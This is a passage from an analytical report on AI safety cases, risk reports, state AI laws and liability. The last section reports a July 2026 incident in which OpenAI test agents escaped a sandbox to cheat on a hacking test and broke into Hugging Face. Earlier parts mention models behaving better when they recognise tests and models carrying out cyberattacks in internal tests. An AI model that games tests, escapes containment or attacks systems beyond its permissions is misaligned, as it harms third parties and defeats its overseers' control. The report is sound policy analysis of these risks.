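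The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind cites the case in the model card, a document describing the model and its tests, but in its later safety framework DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers guessed at 14 purposes that DeepMind might have had, including supporting a release decision, pre-empting criticism and heading off regulation, but they did not list protection in court.

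Some of the criticism is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research, because the reviewers judged it by the standards for a release decision. They also praise its clear main claim, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to publish them, and they found the case unusually open about what could defeat its argument. They think the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They worry that criticism like theirs could discourage developers from publishing safety cases.

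### Anthropic's risk reports

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the company's models from summer 2025, as practice for duties that its own safety policy might later impose. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

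The latest is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. It runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is a safety case in all but name, because it argues from eight explicit claims to an overall assessment of risk:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
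3. Severe misalignment that is present throughout a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind in claim 4.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3.
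7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

DeepMind's safety case relied on the model's inability to cause harm. Anthropic's combines inability with arguments from trustworthiness and control, so it can more easily hold up if one part fails. Its weakest point is probably claim 6, where Anthropic has only modest confidence in its safeguards and so relies heavily on claim 3.

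Anthropic supports claim 3 with its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. The combined strength of these four reasons depends on whether a single flaw could undermine them all. Suppose a sceptic initially sees a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and thinks each piece of evidence is half as likely if the models are misaligned as if they are not. Four independent pieces would reduce that chance to about 1.5%. If a shared flaw made all four worth only as much as one, it would still be 11%.

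One such flaw would be that models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could undermine the evidence from both the tests of the current models and its experience with earlier ones.

Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. By contrast, after a duct burst on a Nimrod in 2004, nobody dealt with the hazard that later destroyed an aircraft.

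Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing failures. Filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web puts the number of chats at 133 million. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several other failures. For example, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring.

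A lawyer concerned only with defending Anthropic in court would probably have wanted to remove these passages, so they are some evidence against a purely legal motive. They are not conclusive, because a company can also gain from admitting early to something that might come out in a lawsuit.

### Where METR disagreed

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR usually agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disagreed about how well Anthropic had supported its conclusions.

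METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. The reviewers were confident partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence for continuing to offer the model, but it could not have justified the release because it didn't exist yet. Like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, a few weeks without a major incident are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

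METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic prepared changes to the text, but METR reached the same verdict when it reviewed the case again with those changes in mind.

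The August report led to a more specific dispute about Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public account with the private version it gave METR. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up progress considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its best estimate in the private version was just under two, and it added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

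METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Anthropic may not have intended to mislead anyone, because the speed-up is very hard to measure. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Given that range, nobody can confidently say whether the company had passed a threshold of two. SiliconANGLE also notes that Anthropic publicly admitted being less confident in its assessment. Still, the public wording made the matter sound more settled than the private wording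 did. This is the clearest sign in either company's documents that the intended audience affected what the developer wrote.

The public also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

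Commercial secrecy can therefore leave the public with as little information as legal caution does. An outsider who sees only the redacted version cannot tell which of the two led to the redactions.

The misalignment section, which sets out Anthropic's eight claims, received a lighter review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

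### What a bad finding would require of Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, so a worrying risk report no longer triggers a pause promised in advance. Executives can still delay a model because of such a report, and governments and customers can still learn of the risk from it. But if Anthropic did cross its threshold for automated research in the summer, outsiders could not hold it to a promise to pause.

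Anthropic also sets the thresholds itself, and it updated those for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between the previous report and the August one. It may have had good reasons, and a developer should correct a badly drawn threshold. But a limit constrains a company less when the company can change it between reports.

Timing also limits the reports' usefulness. The August report covers the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, when Anthropic's staff were already heavily using Model 2, its most capable model. METR published its review of the research section on 5 November. By then, METR had also published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The review could influence Anthropic's next report, but it came too late to affect any decision about the July models.

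An argument could have more effect in Anthropic's review before its staff start using a model. The report has a separate section on this review, but outsiders can't easily tell how often it changes a decision. The Next Web says Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but the reasons could be unrelated to safety, such as cost or a better model on the way.

### Should a safety case shape the model?

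Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases come too late for a more basic reason. Developers build a model, test it and then argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They also test it, for example by simulating a collision with birds, but the test is one step in a much longer argument that the engine is safe.

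In their approach, a developer would start the safety case before training and update it until it retired the model. The developer would first try to remove each hazard, then reduce what it could not remove, and finally decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For knowledge about weapons, that could mean looking at the training data first, then training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then adding safeguards for requests that still got through. Managers could also consider the danger of a new design, such as a model that performs better but whose reasoning is harder for people to follow, before anyone built it.

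This criticism applies well to DeepMind's case, which consists largely of tests on finished models. It applies less well to Anthropic's, because one of the four reasons for claim 3 is about how the company trained its models, and the report discloses mistakes in training. But Anthropic uses this information mainly to judge existing models, whereas Feakins and colleagues want the argument to influence the training itself.

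Starting the safety case earlier would probably help with prevention, since changing a plan is easier than abandoning a finished model. It could also strengthen a legal defence. Feakins and colleagues say one benefit of the process is that it documents for others that the developer took the right actions at the right time. But it would also leave many more drafts and discarded options for an opposing lawyer to request.

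The comparison with aircraft engines is limited because an engineer can usually explain why a part will bear a load, but nobody can yet explain a large model's behaviour in that way. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for frontier AI, and that developers cannot completely remove weapons knowledge from such large training datasets. Their own example is a basic outline that no developer has tried on a real model. Even so, developers could keep a dated list of hazards and the decisions made about them without fully understanding the model.

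### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably fail to show convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is very low. He also doubts that they would stop if they failed.

Events since then mostly support him. Anthropic raised its own risk rating as its models improved, and it gave up its promise to pause. Barrett and colleagues, who favour safety cases, think that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision. High assurance may still be possible, but neither company has publicly shown anything close to it.

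Greenblatt also thinks safety cases are bad for people's thinking, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think his criticism is right about current AI safety cases, which could end up providing safety only on paper, but not about the method itself. Their reply would be more persuasive if there were better evidence from older industries that the method works.

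The DeepMind review provides a small test of whether the structure helps people think. The reviewers reported that they had written down many of their eventual criticisms as doubts on first reading, and that those with more experience of AI and safety engineering found problems more easily. This suggests that expertise mattered more than the formal method. However, the team had just studied the method, so their first reading was not a fair baseline for judging what the method added.

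A clear argument probably helps its readers more than its writers. DeepMind wrote down the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, so the reviewers could test it against the CrowdStrike failure. If DeepMind had published only its test scores, that premise might have gone unnoticed. Barrett and colleagues add that a safety case improves understanding only if the organisation uses it for that purpose rather than treating it as a "compliance deliverable".

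Anthropic's August report does some of what Greenblatt wants. It rates the risk without claiming to have eliminated it, and it sets out limitations and past mistakes. But the difference between its public and private wording suggests that there is still pressure to reach a reassuring answer.

### The six signs

The table applies the six signs of a safety case that could prevent harm.

| Sign | DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic's August 2026 report |
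|---|---|---|
| The developer wrote it before the decision | Unknown; the paper came out in May 2025, after an experimental release in March | No for the report, because staff were already using the models; unknown for the earlier internal review |
| It could have changed the decision | Unknown | Unknown, and Anthropic had no commitment to pause unilaterally |
| It records open doubts | Yes, but with no estimate of the risk they leave | Yes, along with the company's own mistakes |
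| Someone able to refuse it read it | Unknown inside the company; the outside reviewers had no such power | Unknown inside the company; METR had no such power |
| The developer revises it when evidence changes | Unknown; DeepMind gave it a limited life but no measurable trigger for revision | Yes; Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after the cyber incidents |
| It covers precautions that are hard to prove | Very little; DeepMind does not describe oversight in practice | Partly; Anthropic describes its monitoring and the limits of that monitoring |

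Both companies do well on recording doubts, the sign least likely to appear if their motive were purely legal. But it is largely unknown whether either company shows the second and fourth signs, which matter most. Mowshowitz notes that a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed parts of it anyway, but a critical review could not stop Anthropic from using a model.

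The last sign is worth checking by experiment. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A reader could not have found them from a written description, and Claim 5 of the August report depends on safeguards like this monitoring.

Neither company's document contains direct evidence of a legal motive. The main fault in DeepMind's case is that a central premise rests on an analogy, which looks more like sincere overconfidence than a legal motive. Anthropic's more confident public wording is harder to explain because it could have come from legal caution, commercial secrecy or a wish to reassure the public. Only the drafts and the discussions around them would show which.

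## What do AI laws and lawsuits reward?

Outsiders can rarely read a developer's drafts, but they can read the laws it has to obey and work out what conduct those laws reward. America's new state laws on frontier AI penalise developers for breaking promises and making false statements, and leave harm to ordinary lawsuits.

### What California requires

The California Legislature passed the first of these laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

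SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten topics, such as the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside testers, and the review of evidence before a release. The developer decides what to promise on each. The law sets no limit on risk and does not require an argument that a model is safe enough, so a framework can comply without containing a safety case.

The developer must also publish a report on each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. The report can come out on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object before the model is out. About every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Journalists cannot obtain these summaries through a public records request, but SB 53 does not stop an opposing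 lawyer from asking for the developer's own copies in discovery.

SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a framework or block a release. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report what it must, misleads people about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. If a model caused a thousand deaths, a developer that had published what it must, followed its framework, told the truth and reported the incident on time would owe nothing under SB 53. The victims could still sue under other laws, because SB 53 does not change their existing rights.

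### The advantage of promising little

A developer might promise in its framework that an outside team will attack each new model's safeguards for three weeks, and that it will delay the release if the team gets through. Another might promise to "consider external testing where appropriate". If a rival then launches a better model and both companies hurry, the first would break the law by cutting its testing to one week, while the second could skip outside testing entirely and probably not break the law.

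A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less than it intends to do. The developer could still do more than it promised, so this advice would not by itself make the model more dangerous. But engineers who want time for testing could no longer tell their managers that skipping tests was illegal.

The small penalty limits this effect. Even the smallest company covered, with about $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. A fine that small gives a developer little reason either to weaken its promises or to keep them. The developer is probably in greater danger from a victim's lawyer, who would use the broken promise as evidence of negligence in a much larger case.

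The Attorney General might also argue that a developer who publishes an empty framework has violated SB 53, which penalises failure to publish a "compliant document". It is unclear how much detail a court would require, but if it would require very little, developers have good reason to be vague.

A developer can also weaken its framework after publishing it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rule like this lets the public see when a company abandons a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but does not prevent the company from doing so.

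SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Because sincere belief is not enough without reasonable grounds, developers have a reason to check their claims and keep the evidence. But the exception may protect wording that is merely too reassuring. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research. This agreed with its private best estimate, although it privately thought a doubling was plausible. The Attorney General would probably struggle to penalise a statement like that.

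Whistleblower protection may do more for prevention than the framework does. A developer cannot punish employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks for warning the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, of a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors every quarter. An engineer can use either route to raise a doubt that somebody has removed from the published document.

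### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this approach as an answer to a dilemma. If governments write detailed rules too early, they may lock in methods that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 leaves the choice of safety practices to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

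This is a good argument against the kind of prescriptive rules Leveson prefers. Even a disappointing set of frameworks would show legislators which promises companies avoid making.

But the argument depends on verification, and SB 53 requires little of it. Developers must describe how they use outside testers, but the Act does not require them to hire any, nor does it give officials a right to inspect models. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes a plan for audits from 2030, which the final law omits. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement to publicly disclose risk assessments for internal use.

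Singer and colleagues acknowledge that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: one writer to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. These moves don't refute their case, but they are a reason to look for support from people less connected to the AI companies or the government.

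### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, so that office could eventually decide how specific a framework must be. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

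Illinois restored the audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result. It must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but may redact it.

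This improves on California's law, because an outsider will compare the developer's promises with its conduct. But the auditor checks compliance, so companies have to meet only their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran all the tests in its framework even if none of them could have found the danger. The railway inspector made much the same complaint when he told Lord Cullen that auditors "chase paper trails". Illinois does require a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority, and this could reveal problems that a checklist would miss.

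The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and signing is voluntary. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company that signs must send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model that could pose very large-scale risks. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. A reviewer can therefore challenge the argument, as Barrett and colleagues did with DeepMind's.

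A company does not need the AI Office to accept its report before releasing a model. But under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

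| Regime | What the developer writes | Who reads it | Can anyone refuse it? | What can bring a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of internal risks | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal risks | No | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, broken promises |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar documents | The public and the Department of Financial Services | No approval step before release | Broadly the same as in California |
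| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | Similar documents, plus an auditor's report | The public, an independent auditor, the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General | No; the auditor can criticise but not block | Broadly the same, with up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU code and AI Act | A framework and a justification of each model's risks | The AI Office | Not before release, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Breach of the AI Act's duties on assessing and reducing risk |

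Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer cannot easily avoid their laws. But a developer that mainly wants to avoid legal trouble there can concentrate on completing its documents, making promises it can keep and saying nothing false, all of which it could do while still releasing a dangerous model.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

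Attorneys general can also sue under older laws that prohibit misleading consumers. In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI under such laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT and conversations that encouraged suicide.

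Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of undermining safety for profit while misleading people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. The testing allegation is the one closest to safety cases. The states also say the dangers were foreseeable, including the danger from AI agents that hacked other companies. California has sued separately over one such attack, on the AI company Hugging Face.

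OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The version for teenagers has safeguards meant to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content, and outside experts review OpenAI's policies and the model's behaviour. OpenAI said it was reviewing other "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the Hugging Face attack. It also wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

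All the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced the version for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous. These are still only allegations, and they concern what OpenAI told the public about a consumer product, so they don't show how a court would treat a technical safety case.

Lawsuits show why a strong statement about safety is risky. In a negligence case, a developer can defend itself by showing that its testing was reasonable. In a deception case, that may not be enough, because the court also asks whether the developer gave the public an accurate account of the testing. The sums can also be large. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, involving nearly every state. That is 18,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

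Consider three ways to describe the cyber tests from the earlier example:

- "Our model cannot help an amateur attack a water company."
- "Our model scored below apprentice level on 40 challenges. We did not test it with the best hacking tools."
- "We take safety extremely seriously."

If one amateur succeeds with the model's help, the first statement is false, but the second is still true and would have helped a reviewer before the attack. The third contains no information, but a lawyer would struggle to prove it false. American courts often treat such vague boasts as "puffery", sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on.

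A developer who fears a deception claim therefore has a reason to abandon the first statement, but not to prefer the second to the third. The second may even be riskier in a negligence case, because it records a gap that the developer knew about. Whether lawsuits make safety statements more accurate or just vaguer probably depends on whether some other rule requires detail. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to summarise their test results, but no comparable rule applies to advertisements.

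### A shield for publishing a report

An Illinois bill would have rewarded paperwork much more than SB 53 does. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, in February 2026. It covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by an AI acting on its own.

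A developer would not have been liable for such a disaster if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. Before the release, it published a safety protocol and followed it.
3. At the release, it published a report summarising its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing and thresholds, and the developer could redact proprietary information. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, regardless of how well the models did in the tests.

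OpenAI supported the bill, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill offered "near total protection" in exchange for "a very weak requirement". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would require public safety plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

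Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project gave SB 3444 little chance of passing. He cited his group's poll, in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though an advocacy group's poll deserves some caution. As Wisor expected, the bill never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026). After several extended deadlines, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. About six weeks later, Governor Pritzker signed the audit law instead.

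SB 3444 would have removed liability for negligence in the disasters that safety cases are supposed to prevent. It would also have given developers a reason not to look for danger. The bill did not protect reckless developers, and recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. A developer that found a serious weakness, wrote it down and released the model anyway might therefore have lost its protection from liability. One that never looked would probably have been only negligent and could have kept that protection.

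Lawyers also use the phrase "safe harbour" for a much milder rule in the laws that did pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) applies it to provisions that let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent standard. California's provision covers only incident reporting. It spares a developer from reporting twice but does not protect it from victims' lawsuits.

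### The Treasury's refusal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He called liability the best way to guarantee safety, according to Bracken (2026) in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. A week later, Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent had again rejected an exemption on CNBC. He said companies could not warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to take over their liability.

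Bessent seems to have overstated what Anthropic asked for. Bracken notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. Such a waiver would be very different from immunity after a disaster. Bessent's charge fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI had supported SB 3444.

His faith in liability is also only partly justified. In the earlier worked example, liability for negligence led the developer to buy paperwork, and neither negligence nor strict liability led it to buy containment when it could pay at most $500 million. SB 3444 would have removed a reason to prevent harm. Refusing a liability shield keeps that reason but does not make it strong enough.

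### Filing a document or passing a test

The effect of a liability shield depends heavily on what a developer must do to earn it. In the same worked example, the developer has an expected liability of $60 million a year and can buy containment for $10 million. If it can remove its liability by publishing a protocol and a report, containment saves it nothing. It will publish them and not buy containment, and the expected harm to everyone else will stay at $100 million a year.

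Now suppose that the developer gets the shield only if an outside team fails to break its containment. A developer with containment always passes, while one without it passes half the time. Without containment, the developer's expected liability is therefore $30 million, so it is worth spending $10 million on containment to be sure of passing. The expected harm then falls to $50 million. The test can be fairly weak, because containment is worth buying as long as the testers catch more than one in six developers that lack it.

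But this assumes that the developer gets only one test and must submit the result. If a developer that skips containment can hire three teams and submit the best result, its chance of fooling at least one team rises to 87.5%. Its expected liability then falls to $7.5 million, and skipping containment becomes cheaper, provided the tests cost little.

Even when the test is honest, a developer with a full shield has no legal reason to take precautions that the test doesn't measure, or to respond to a new method of attack before the next test. A weaker reward would avoid some of this. For example, a court could presume that a developer with a recent pass had taken reasonable care, but let victims prove otherwise.

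Illinois's audit law already has some of the rules a good test would need, such as the ban on paying for a favourable result, but the developer chooses its auditor.

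## What role did safety documents play in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The incident is useful for examining what safety documents do, because OpenAI had published a framework for managing such risks six weeks earlier and has published much more since.

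OpenAI gave its own account in a technical report in late August. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were trying to cheat on the test and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. They gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code collections.

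### What OpenAI had written beforehand

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, is the document that California's SB 53 requires and also summarises what the European code of practice calls for. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI wrote in the governance framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. It added that "environments are continuously monitored". Both statements may have been literally true of the July tests, since the test environment had barriers and a cybersecurity tool was monitoring the network. But readers could not learn from either statement how capable a model the barriers could contain.

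OpenAI also had more relevant monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or evasion. It had focused this monitoring on staff using models for coding and had paid less attention to research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

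OpenAI's governance framework defines the risks it covers to include harm from a model's development, but OpenAI applies its process for assessing those risks only to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. This leaves a gap for prototypes under test, which fit neither category well. The definition also focuses on disasters of the size that SB 53 covers, and the known damage at Hugging Face was far smaller. OpenAI described most of its risk levels for loss of control, the most relevant risk category, as "exploratory".

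OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's testing, when it launches the model. A prototype that it never meant to launch would therefore not normally have one.

The closest the governance framework comes to a safety case is a promise to justify a model's risks in writing, as the European code specifies. OpenAI's technical report does not mention any such justification for the July tests. The published framework named the general hazard but included no argument that the test environment would contain the model being tested.

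That argument would have been worth having, because the tests that supply evidence for safety cases can themselves be dangerous. To show that its model cannot help an attacker, a developer has to test the model at its most capable, which often means removing safeguards. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test when they ran with the set-up and instructions from its products. The results are preliminary, but they suggest how much protection the testers had given up.

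### The warnings before the attack

On 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

A second alert came on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

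A safety case should have governed the decision to restart on 7 July. In its narrative of events, OpenAI gives the restart one short sentence and does not explain who approved it or on what grounds. It adds that the leaders responsible for incidents had not yet grasped the significance of the agents communicating with each other. The technical passages are far more detailed, down to the 22 administrator accounts that responders removed later in July. An engineer could learn a lot from the report about building a stronger test environment, but much less about why people carried on after the warnings.

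OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found. But it restarted without confirming that the agents had no other way out, and they found one within a day.

OpenAI also had a clue about why agents kept trying. The hacking test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Someone listing hazards in advance could have asked what a very persistent agent would do if it had no honest way to succeed. An agent had already tried to get around its restrictions in May, when OpenAI accidentally gave it an impossible task, so OpenAI is too generous in calling the attack the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". An attack on another company was harder to foresee than an attempt to escape, though.

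### California's complaint

California's lawsuit of 16 November treats the attack as foreseeable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but has not yet had to prove them. They include the following:

- OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and this was misleading.
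- It did not follow its own internal policies, and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- It has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It answered subpoenas with little more than public material, some of it "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws.

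The allegation about assurances shows how a safety document can become a liability. The state does not specify in its opening pages which statements it means. If it relies on the phrase "continuously monitored", a court may have to decide whether a statement can mislead the public even though some monitoring was in place. OpenAI could have avoided that problem, and shown reviewers where to look, by writing that its monitoring did not yet cover experimental models.

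The state says that OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80, which suggests that the company handed over at least some substantive information. However, the opening pages do not define a loss of control, so the total might mix serious attacks with minor breaches. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports the state's complaint that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how many were near misses that should have stopped a test.

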